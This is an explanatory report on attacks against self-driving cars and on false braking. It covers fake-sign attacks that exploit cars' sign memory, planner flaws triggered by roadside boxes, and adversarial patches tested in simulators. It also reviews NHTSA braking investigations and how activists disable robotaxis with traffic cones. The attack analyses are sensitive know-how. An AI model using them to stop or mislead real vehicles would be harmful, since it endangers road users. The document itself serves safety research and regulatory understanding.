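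Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, including the decoy, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand.

The 6.67% also does not measure how often an appearing attack would work on these cars. Each test of false signs on production cars has covered only one or two models, and Wang and colleagues did not run any such tests. However, their findings about how the cars store signs suggest that appearing attacks could be the easier kind.

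### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a real sign for one to three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time, even after 60 seconds. A stored stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the sign's location, and a stored speed limit appeared as the car passed that location.

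These cars remember a sign until they have passed its location, however long that takes, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object after a few seconds. The researchers call this design spatial memorisation. It makes sense for real signs, since a stop sign still applies if a lorry blocks the camera's view of it.

It also changes what an attacker has to achieve. To hide a sign, the attack must work at every moment at which the car could recognise and store it. To create a false sign, the attack has to work at only one. If there are n such moments, each attack succeeds with probability p at each of them, and the moments are independent, then the probabilities of success are:

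appearing attack: 1 − (1 − p)^n

hiding attack: p^n

The appearing attack fails only if all n attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^n. A single success puts the false sign in memory, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the first formula. With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the appearing attack succeeds 96.9% of the time and the hiding attack 3.1%.

| Chance of success at each of 5 moments | Appearing attack | Hiding attack |
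|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |

Five moments is a reasonable number for a sign in view for five seconds, because the cars needed at most one second to store it. With only two moments, an attack with a 50% chance of working at each moment would succeed 75% of the time if it created a sign and 25% of the time if it hid one.

### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

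The outcomes at different moments are not really independent, because the same print, light and network are involved throughout an approach. An attack that fails at one moment is likely to fail at the next. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, an attack with a 50% chance of success at each moment would succeed on half of all approaches, whether it created a sign or hid one.

Averaging over several cars causes the same problem. Suppose a pattern works 90% of the time at each moment on half of all car models and never on the rest. Its average is 45%, so with five moments the formula gives an appearing attack a 95% chance of success on each approach. The true figure would be 50%, because more moments do not help against a car that never responds to the pattern. The results on the four commercial cars look similar, since every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three.

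If an appearing attack and a hiding attack have the same chance of working at each moment, the appearing attack is at least as likely to succeed overall, because it needs to work only once while the hiding attack must work every time. This is true however strongly success at one moment is correlated with success at another. In practice the chances may differ, and appearing patterns have often transferred less well to unfamiliar detectors than hiding patterns, which could cancel some of the advantage.

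Wang and colleagues use a more detailed formula, which allows the success rate to change with distance. For an appearing attack, it is

1 − product over all segments of (1 − f_i)^(d ÷ (n × v × t))

Here d is the distance from which the car normally detects the sign. This distance is divided into n segments, and f_i is the share of frames in segment i in which the attack succeeds. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time in which it can store a sign. The exponent is the number of times the car can store a sign in each segment. For a hiding attack, the formula multiplies the values of f_i instead, with the same exponent. If the success rate is the same at every distance, both formulas reduce to the simpler ones.

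This handles one failure of independence well, because an attack that works only at close range gets a high f_i there and a low one elsewhere. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack fails in every frame of one half of the approach and works in every frame of the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but on a car with spatial memorisation the attack would create a false sign every time and never hide a real one. Within a segment, however, the formula still treats the moments as independent.

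The researchers applied it to printed attacks they had measured outdoors at up to 30 metres. In a white-box test, the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues fooled the detector in 87.1% of frames, about three times as often as their appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack did better, with an estimated success rate of 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. On six unfamiliar detectors, the estimates were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding. The hiding pattern from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* dropped from 47.5% to 5.2%, largely because it worked in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

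These estimates depend heavily on t, the time the car needs to store a sign, which nobody has measured for times shorter than one second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. A weak appearing attack might fool 5% of frames at every distance up to 30 metres. Against a car travelling at 30 mph, the formula gives this attack a success rate of 11% if the car needs a full second to store a sign, and 90% if it needs only 0.05 seconds.

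A car may also combine memory with confirmation, storing a sign only after six detections in a row. In the earlier one-second example, an attack that fools the detector in half of all frames has a 19% chance of producing such a run. Over five seconds, the chance rises to about 70%, and a single run is enough for the car to remember the false sign. An attack that works in 20% of frames has only a 0.7% chance over the same five seconds. Confirmation can therefore protect a car with spatial memorisation, but mainly against weak attacks.

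The formula also counts a false sign as a success even if the car first detects it from 5 metres away. Detection at that distance may be enough to change the displayed speed limit, but it leaves a fast car little room to brake.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason hiding attacks work poorly on commercial cars. Their data support this only weakly. The one car they fooled has spatial memorisation, and the car without it recognised the stop sign in every attack. Differences between the cars' networks must matter too, but because those networks are secret, the researchers could not separate the two causes.

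### Planners that stop for objects beside the road

Once the car has accepted an object, the planner decides whether to respond. Some planners stop for objects that are not in the way, so even a false pedestrian on the pavement may stop the car. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.

The testing program PlanFuzz starts from rules about ordinary driving, for example that a box completely outside the lane should not make a car in that lane stop. It then adds objects that meet the rule's conditions and moves them, favouring positions that bring the planner's calculations closer to a decision to stop. PlanFuzz gave the planners the correct position and size of every object, so detection errors could not have caused the results.

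PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight could prevent the car from reaching its destination, and seven of those could stop it permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the flaws to excessive caution and one to a probable programming error.

One of the Apollo flaws can make the planner treat an empty lane as blocked. The planner keeps 0.4 metres away from any stationary object, so a box just outside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide reduces the free space to 1.9 metres. That is less than the car width of 2.11 metres that the planner uses.

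Autoware kept an even larger distance of 1.2 metres. In a simulator, two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane made the car stop about 10 metres away. It was still stopped half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never move.

Two parked bicycles had a similar effect on Apollo at a four-way stop. The planner waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived first, and it counts any within 5 metres of the centre of a lane. The bicycles were parked off the road but within that distance, and because they never left, the car never took its turn. In another case, Apollo gave up a lane change because a car was following close behind it, even though the target lane was empty.

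To check the Autoware result with real sensor data, the researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ by hand between a cardboard box and a rubbish bin in a car park. They then gave the recorded lidar data to Autoware, which decided to stop in every frame. This makes the simulated result more credible, but the software was not controlling the car.

All these objects were real and the planners had their correct locations, so the experiments did not involve false positives. But they suggest that an attacker who can create a false object may not have to place it in the lane. Wan and colleagues mention sensor spoofing as a possible way to exploit such flaws but did not test it. Their results are specific to old open-source software, although the Apollo flaws were still in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

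The eight flaws caused by caution are harder to fix than a bug. With a smaller safety margin, the car would stop less often for boxes but might come too close to a person. The researchers suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows down, since a slow car needs less space. The design would still have to account for the vehicle's size and the road's condition.

### Tests on whole driving systems

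Each of these steps can change the outcome, so researchers have increasingly tested attacks on complete driving systems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Wang and colleagues that an attack can make more than 70% of detections fail without affecting a system that includes tracking, planning and control.

Stopping a car appears to be easier than steering it off course. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator without changing their code. The researchers knew the details of each program's neural network but had no access to the rest of the program. Patches designed to stop the car often worked across the programs, while those meant to steer it needed more adaptation to each one.

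The difference came partly from how the programs processed the network's output. Two of them, NEAT and TCP, compare the network's planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steer towards that point if the path points too far away from it. A feedback controller that turns the planned path into steering commands could also weaken the attack. GPS can show that a sudden turn does not fit the route, but not whether a pedestrian is ahead, which may be why stopping attacks were harder to overrule.

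None of the three programs runs in a commercial car, and all of them rely on cameras. A program that also used lidar might ignore the patches.

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much size and duration can matter. The researchers altered a picture of a red camellia so that a detector would report a stop sign, while people would still see a flower. They made the picture using the detector YOLOv5 and tested it in the CARLA simulator on a separate driving program, Transfuser++. When they put the flower on a sign pole, the simulated car stopped much as it did for a real stop sign.

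The same picture on a pedestrian's T-shirt never stopped the car in ten runs. It did bias the program towards detecting a stop sign, but a shirt is much smaller than a sign. The researchers then split the flower between two pedestrians, one standing slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. This also failed while the pedestrians stood still, but when they walked along with the car and stayed in view for longer, the car came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs.

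This is not a very practical way to stop traffic, because the pedestrians have to keep pace with the car and stay correctly aligned. The researchers tested it only in a simulator, in clear midday weather. A car that remembers signs might need to see the flower for much less time, but they did not test one.

End-to-end systems can also respond very differently to the same kind of attack. *Off the Rails* (2026) added printable patches to recorded drives. With the patches, the planner DiffusionDrive chose a path dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%. Another planner, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its driving score. But it was much more vulnerable to digital attacks, so its resistance to these patches does not mean that it is generally robust.

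Recorded drives are also limited because the planner's decisions do not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, those decisions move the car and change what the camera records next. *AD²* (2026) notes that errors can build up in this way, and that researchers have done very little closed-loop testing of attacks on end-to-end driving systems.

Closed-loop results can also be hard to interpret. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text given to driving models that combine images with language, and the simulated cars became more likely to collide or enter the wrong lane. But in some cases the attack seemed to reduce one kind of accident, because the car was already driving badly and the disturbance replaced one failure with another. Larger errors in the planned path did not reliably lead to more harm.

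Braking for a false stop sign could help the attacker. A car that slows from 30 to 15 mph captures twice as many frames per metre of road, so the first light braking could give the detector the extra frames it needs to confirm the sign, bringing the car to a stop.

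## False braking without an attacker, and the cost of suppressing it

Researchers test attacks on closed roads, usually with nobody driving close behind, so drivers' complaints about false braking are a better guide to what happens in traffic. These complaints don't involve attackers, but the driver behind has to react in the same way whether a shadow or a projector made the car in front brake.

### Complaints about Teslas on open roads

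In late 2021, a growing number of American Tesla owners complained that their cars slowed suddenly for no visible reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened investigation PE22002 on 16 February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints. The investigation covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). NHTSA had 758 complaints by 4 May, when it wrote to Tesla for data (NHTSA, 2022).

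The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Excluding duplicates, it reports about 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's own records. It also gives a "count of unique VIN's" (vehicle identification numbers) of 3,547. If this is the number of cars involved in the incidents, those cars averaged about seven incidents each, and more than 99% of the cars covered had none on record.

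In a typical complaint, a car was travelling at highway speed on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. The car slowed by 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many complaints described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions.

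The complaints concerned Tesla's cruise control and the Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems built on it. NHTSA treated automatic emergency braking as a separate system because it monitors for collisions even when those systems are off and gives audible and visual warnings when it brakes.

A shadow mistaken for an obstacle would explain many of the complaints, but the closing document does not identify what the software detected. *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), a letter from NHTSA to Tesla, provides some evidence of false positives. In it, NHTSA refers to 148 video clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns" and asks how fast the car was going and how hard it braked in each. The letter does not give the total number of clips reviewed, so it does not show what share of the incidents were false positives.

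Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the switch. Removing the radar could plausibly have increased false braking, because the software lost a measurement that might have contradicted the cameras. But the timing is weak evidence of a cause. The older Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian had radar, so having radar did not guarantee that the software would use it to reject a false object.

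Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce false braking. Reports of it fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but these numbers are a poor measure of how much. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage, so part of the later fall may be due to fading publicity. Drivers may also have stopped reporting false braking once they learned to override it.

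NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency did so because the demonstrated hazard was low and incidents had dropped sharply. But the closing document states that the decision is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

### Why a brief slowdown seldom causes a collision

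It may seem surprising that 25,900 incidents led to no identified collisions. A simple calculation makes it less so. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and the one in front suddenly slows. The driver behind copies the braking exactly, but 1.5 seconds late. That driver therefore spends 1.5 seconds longer at the original speed and 1.5 seconds less at the lower one, so the gap between the cars shrinks by

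gap lost = speed drop × 1.5 seconds

A drop of 15 mph (6.7 metres a second) shortens the gap to the car behind by about 10 metres, and a full stop from 70 mph shortens it by about 47 metres.

The starting gap determines whether the cars collide. Drivers often judge this gap in seconds, by how long they take to reach the place where the car in front is now. At 70 mph, a two-second gap is about 63 metres and a one-second gap is about 31. The table gives the shortest following time that avoids a collision, which is the 1.5-second delay multiplied by the speed drop and divided by the starting speed.

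| Speed drop from 70 mph | Gap lost | Shortest safe following time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 3.4 m | 0.11 seconds |
| 15 mph | 10.1 m | 0.32 seconds |
| 20 mph | 13.4 m | 0.43 seconds |
| 70 mph (full stop) | 46.9 m | 1.5 seconds |

A driver following only one second behind can avoid hitting a car that slows by 20 mph, but would hit one that came to a full stop. The Tesla drivers who pressed the accelerator therefore kept the slowdown small enough for the drivers behind to avoid a collision.

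A driver who looks away for three seconds loses twice as much gap as the table shows. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle behind can brake as hard as the one in front. Slowing by 10 mph over 3 seconds is gentle braking, about 0.15 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. Slowing by 20 mph in 1 second is about 0.9 g, near the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. A loaded lorry cannot brake that hard, so it would lose much more of its gap.

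The Tesla record is not good evidence that false braking in a driverless car would be harmless, because nobody would be there to press the accelerator. The car might brake to a standstill, and a following time of one second would no longer be enough for the vehicle behind. One second would also be too short if an attack kept a false object in view until the car stopped.

### Emergency braking with reported injuries

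Other records do include crashes. Most of these records concern automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard when its software predicts an imminent collision. NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord to a more detailed stage in April 2024. It did the same for two other Honda models (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025) and for Daimler heavy trucks (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). The figures for Volkswagen come from *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), and those for Hyundai come from its recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026).

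| Vehicles | Reports | Reports of a crash | Reports of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 2 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 264 | 2 | 8 |
| Daimler trucks (Freightliner and Western Star) | 347 | 24 | 13 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 376 | 4 | 4 alleged injuries |

The crash and injury figures for the CR-V and Accord combine complaints to NHTSA with reports from Honda and other sources. The complaints alone alleged 31 crashes and 50 injuries. One of the Daimler reports involved a death.

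Dividing crashes by reports would not give the risk of a crash, because drivers are more likely to report braking that ended in a collision than braking that lasted half a second, and the companies collected reports in different ways. NHTSA says only that the Honda, Volkswagen and Daimler reports "may relate" to the alleged defect. Honda attributed some complaints to customers who did not understand the system's limits, and many owners reported that dealers either could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. Drivers and dealers can disagree about whether the same braking was a fault, so complaint counts don't measure how many obstacles were false.

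At least 46 of the 93 CR-V and Accord reports of injury did not involve a crash, since there were only 47 crashes. Volkswagen also had more reports of injury than of crashes. Hard braking may itself have hurt some of the people inside, so the danger does not depend only on the distance to the car behind.

The Daimler investigation has the clearest allegation of false positives. NHTSA says the trucks' emergency braking may "inaccurately identify an object" and command an unexpected stop. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph. By the calculation above, that would shorten the gap to the vehicle behind by little more than 3 metres, so the 24 crashes probably involved longer braking or very close following. NHTSA has not established how many of the crashes resulted from false braking.

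NHTSA also compared braking systems fitted to the same models and years of truck. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar rates of claims, while OnGuard, a different system, had a significantly lower rate. Because the trucks were the same, the difference probably comes from the braking systems. The comparison did not measure how often each system missed a real obstacle, so it does not show whether OnGuard was safer.

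Unwanted emergency braking can also happen when the detected object is real. In the Hyundai recall, which covers 421,078 vehicles, the camera software could brake too early for real vehicles ahead. Hyundai describes this software as "conservatively tuned" to detect frontal crashes. In all four reported crashes, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind. The remedy is new software that brakes at a time and distance closer to what drivers expect, but the recall report contains no figures on how the change affects braking in a real emergency.

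A vehicle can also brake wrongly for a real object if it misjudges where the object is. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks whose software failed to save the radar's settings correctly and went back to a default that placed the radar too far to the left. The truck could then mistake a slow or stationary object in the left lane for one in its own path. Paccar, the manufacturer, estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the defect, and there were no reported injuries. The object and its radar echo were both real, so checking that the object existed would not have prevented the braking.

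### Hard braking by driverless cars

A driverless car can brake for a collision it wrongly predicted, even if it detects everybody around it. NHTSA investigated this problem at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and at Zoox.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports 7,632 hard-braking events among the 1,194 Cruise vehicles it reviewed. The total covers every event above certain limits, such as a minimum rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so it includes stops that may have prevented collisions. NHTSA concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, 4 of which involved both a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist, and an injury.

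Cruise's recall notice, *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), describes three ways the braking could happen when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up behind. The software could wrongly predict that road user's path, the sensors could become less precise at such close range, or the software could respond to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the road user behind. The third is closest to a false positive, but the notice does not attribute particular crashes to it.

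Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall to end the investigation. It counted eight collisions that might be related, and argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Even if that is right, it does not show whether the braking was safe, because a human driver who brakes suddenly has often seen something that the driver behind can see too, while a wrong prediction by the software gives the driver behind no warning.

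At Zoox, the evidence points more clearly to braking triggered by real road users. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) explains that in the two incidents that started the investigation, the car braked for a real road user whose front edge was level with or behind its own. According to NHTSA (2025), a Zoox vehicle might brake unexpectedly hard when a motorcyclist approaches quickly from behind or a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk.

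Zoox acknowledged in its recall that the software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". NHTSA's closing document, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), attributes four collisions partly to the hard braking. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox had only 258 vehicles, while no collisions were identified among 695,000 Teslas, so fleet size alone can't explain the difference. The Zoox vehicles braked hard when somebody was already close by, while the typical Tesla slowed on an open road.

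Both companies changed their software, and NHTSA closed both investigations after seeing data that showed hard braking had become less common. The Cruise updates changed perception, prediction and planning together. A better object detector alone would not have been enough, because the software also has to predict where a real motorcyclist is going.

### The Bay Bridge pile-up

On 24 November 2022, a Tesla Model S slowed abruptly on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, and eight vehicles collided, injuring nine people. The driver told the California Highway Patrol that he had been using Full Self-Driving, and that the car moved into the far-left lane and braked from about 55 mph to about 20 mph.

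Tesla reported to NHTSA that a driver-assistance system had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. This supports part of the driver's account, but it does not prove that the system was still driving when the car braked, or that it had detected a false object. Police could not confirm the driver's account of the software. The pile-up shows how much harm a sudden slowdown in dense traffic can do, but it is not a confirmed case of false braking.

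By the earlier calculation, when a car slows from 55 to 20 mph, the gap behind it shrinks by about 23 metres if the following driver reacts 1.5 seconds late. At 55 mph, a car covers that distance in almost one second. Many drivers in heavy traffic leave about that much room or less, so a slowdown of this size can cause a collision even though the car in front never stops.

### When weak evidence is enough to brake

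Designers could avoid most false braking by making the car wait to brake until an obstacle is nearly certain. Whether they should depends on how much harm false braking does compared with braking late, or not at all, for a real obstacle.

Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real. C_fp is the cost of a false positive, in this case braking for nothing, and C_fn is the cost of a false negative, in this case failing to brake for a real obstacle. If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp, because the braking was a mistake only if the obstacle was false. If it does not brake, its expected cost is p × C_fn. Braking is better when

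p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

If braking for nothing is as bad as missing an obstacle, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle is above 50%. If missing an obstacle is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should brake even when there is a 99.8% chance that nothing is there.

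Few drivers would accept a car that behaved like this. The formula assumes that braking always prevents the collision. If braking prevents only half of the harm, C_fn should be halved, which doubles the threshold to about 0.2%. The formula also requires a true probability, which a detector's confidence score often isn't, so a designer cannot simply set the detector's threshold at 0.001.

The harm from false braking also changes from moment to moment. On an empty road it might be 1 unit, compared with 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian, so the car should brake if the probability of a pedestrian is above about 0.1%. If a motorcyclist is close behind, the harm might be 200 units, which raises the threshold to 200 ÷ 1,200, or about 17%. A car that ignores the traffic behind it will brake too readily in the situations that led to the Zoox and Cruise recalls.

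A car can also respond less drastically than by braking hard, for example by easing off the accelerator. Suppose that easing off does only 0.05 units of harm when the obstacle is false, and prevents a fifth of the harm, or 200 units, when it is real. By the same reasoning, easing off is better than doing nothing once the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 200), or about 0.025%. A car can therefore slow slightly on very weak evidence and brake hard only if the evidence improves. That would produce many small, puzzling slowdowns, but a following driver could cope with most of them.

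An attacker benefits from the same caution. If the car brakes whenever its software estimates at least a 0.1% chance of a pedestrian, a fake pedestrian can be unconvincing and still trigger the brakes.

### How rare a false alarm has to be

Even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms, because a car's camera captures so many frames. At 30 frames a second, it captures 108,000 an hour. If one frame in a million produces a false alarm, a car will have one about every nine hours of driving. For 695,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, that is about 75,000 false alarms a day.

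Real emergencies are rare by comparison. Suppose a car meets one every 1,000 hours and always detects it. It would also have about 108 false alarms in that time, so only 1 alarm in 109, or 0.9%, would be real. This is called the base-rate problem. When an event is very rare, most alarms for it are false even if the detector is almost always right.

If missing an obstacle is 1,000 times worse than braking falsely, the car should still brake for every one of these alarms, because the share that are real, 0.9%, is above the 0.1% threshold. But if real emergencies happened only once every 10,000 hours, that share would fall to about 0.09%, slightly below the threshold, and ignoring every alarm would do less harm on average. The right decision can therefore depend on how often real emergencies happen, even if the detector and the harm from each kind of error stay the same.

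A driver whose car brakes for nothing every nine hours may also switch the system off or stop trusting it, and then it protects nobody. A calculation that treats each alarm separately leaves out this effect, but it gives a manufacturer a good reason to accept fewer detections in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Requiring a detection to persist over several frames would remove most of these errors, though not those caused by a shadow that stays in view. But delaying braking can be the most harmful way to suppress a false alarm.

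### The delay in the Uber crash

Uber used such a delay in its driverless test cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them, a modified Volvo XC90 with a human operator behind the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in 2019.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 mph. The software then switched repeatedly between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

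The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, a feature they called action suppression. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for a way around it, and gave the operator time to take over. According to the NTSB, Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

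After the one-second wait, the car could no longer avoid the collision. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if this would prevent a collision entirely, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation suggests that without the delay, the car would still have hit her, but at about 16 or 17 mph instead of 39. When the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at about 43 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 g, it would have needed about 26 metres to stop. This assumes that full braking starts instantly, so the real impact would have been somewhat faster, but far more people survive an impact at 20 mph than at 39.

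The delay was only one cause of the crash, and probably not the most important. A car travelling at 44 mph can stop in less than three seconds at that rate of braking, so it would have had enough time if the software had predicted her path when it first detected her. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, the car avoided hitting her in 17.

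The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators. Uber had designed the delay on the assumption that a person would be ready to brake. A reliable operator would reduce the expected harm from a missed obstacle in the braking rule, because there would be a second chance to avoid the collision. Once the operator stopped watching, the expected harm was far higher than the designers had assumed. A driverless car has no operator to provide that second chance, so the case for a long delay is even weaker.

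After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed the software to brake even when braking could not completely prevent a collision. A confirmation step need not be dangerous. A car at 43 mph would travel only about 4 metres while waiting for six detections in a row. Uber's car travelled 19 metres during its delay, which began only after the software had identified a collision course.

### False-activation tests in vehicle rules

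Most safety tests for emergency braking put a dummy car or pedestrian in front of the vehicle and check that it brakes. A system that brakes far too often could pass all of these tests, so regulators also need to test how it behaves when there is no danger.

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars and other light vehicles, includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars. The car fails if its emergency braking adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration.

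Both tests use ordinary objects that could confuse a sensor. The steel plate reflects radar strongly but is safe to drive over, and the parked cars are real obstacles outside the vehicle's path. Neither test reproduces the shadows that many Tesla owners described. The limit also permits noticeable braking, since a car braking at just under 0.25 g for three seconds would slow by about 16 mph. The standard covers emergency braking, while the Tesla investigation concerned slowing under cruise control.

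NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking standard in 2024 with a deadline of 1 September 2029. In 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced an extension. Land Line's article *NHTSA* gives the new dates as 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers and a year later for small ones. NHTSA said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" and that manufacturers might be unable to certify their cars in time. False alarms are harder to avoid when cars must brake for more real obstacles, at higher speeds and in the dark, so the extra time may help manufacturers reduce both missed obstacles and false alarms. But until the new deadlines, they don't have to pass the false-activation tests either.

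The standard does not apply to heavy trucks, and US regulators have not yet finished a separate rule for them. In comments on that rule, truck drivers complained that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends caused false braking. Tests that use a steel plate and two parked cars would be poor at detecting those problems.

Many countries outside the United States use UN Regulation 152 to approve emergency braking in cars and small vans. The regulation requires a design that avoids emergency braking when a driver would not recognise an impending collision. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this to the approval authority, including in ordinary situations such as turning at a junction or driving around a curve with a stationary object beside it. This can cover more kinds of false alarm than the two American tests, but the result depends more on how thoroughly the authority examines the evidence.

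Neither set of rules includes tests for deliberate deception, such as a projected pedestrian, a printed pattern that imitates a vehicle, or false lidar and radar signals, so a system that passes may still brake for any of them. Separate cybersecurity rules cover deliberate interference with vehicles.

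## How people stop driverless cars on purpose

People already stop driverless cars deliberately, and the cases in the news mostly involve traffic cones, parked cars or people standing in the road. These methods don't have to fool a neural network. A driverless car tends to stop when its software can't confirm that the way ahead is safe, and it has no driver to move a cone.

### False objects, false meanings and real obstacles

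When software reports a projected image of a pedestrian as a real one, the report is a false positive. Software that reports a traffic cone on the car's bonnet has recognised it correctly, but the cone is misleading because there are no roadworks. Somebody who stands in front of the car is a real obstacle, and the car is right to stop.

A driverless car that reports a poster of a woman as a pedestrian has made a perception error. A car that obeys a stop sign printed on a T-shirt has made a different mistake, because the sign has the same colour, shape and wording as any other stop sign but is not an instruction to traffic. Videos that circulated in 2024 appeared to show Waymo cars stopping for a man in such a shirt. A car may also stop for any person close to the road, so a comparison with the same man in a plain shirt would be needed to tell whether the printed sign made the cars stop.

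Each kind of interference needs a different remedy. Lidar can help against a false object such as a projection, but it is little use against a traffic cone that marks no real hazard, because lidar would detect the cone too. Better perception does not help against a real obstacle, such as a person blocking the car, because the car should stop for it.

### Cones in San Francisco and Denver

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel made the traffic cone widely known as a way to stop driverless cars. The group was campaigning against the expansion of Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*), and it posted a video of members disabling cars by placing cones on their bonnets. *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* (Stumpf, 2023) quotes the group's instructions: "All you need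 is a cone and an empty AV". Choosing empty cars avoids stranding passengers, but the stopped cars still hold up the traffic behind them. Waymo replied that the group had misunderstood how its cars work, called the protest vandalism, and said it would notify the police of unsafe interference.

Journalists disagree about why a cone on the bonnet stops a driverless car. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, writes that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car is not allowed to pass. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes that the cone obstructs the cameras. If Tangermann is right, another object that blocked the cameras, such as a cardboard box, could also stop the car. Neither journalist cites a test that would show which explanation is correct.

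In Denver, one man has repeatedly used cones against Waymo cars. Waymo opened its service there in September 2026, and by late November its investigators had linked him to about 30 incidents, seven of them in October. According to the police report described in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, he stopped his car in front of a Waymo, got out, placed orange cones around the Waymo and threw eggs at it. In some incidents he threw the eggs from inside his car.

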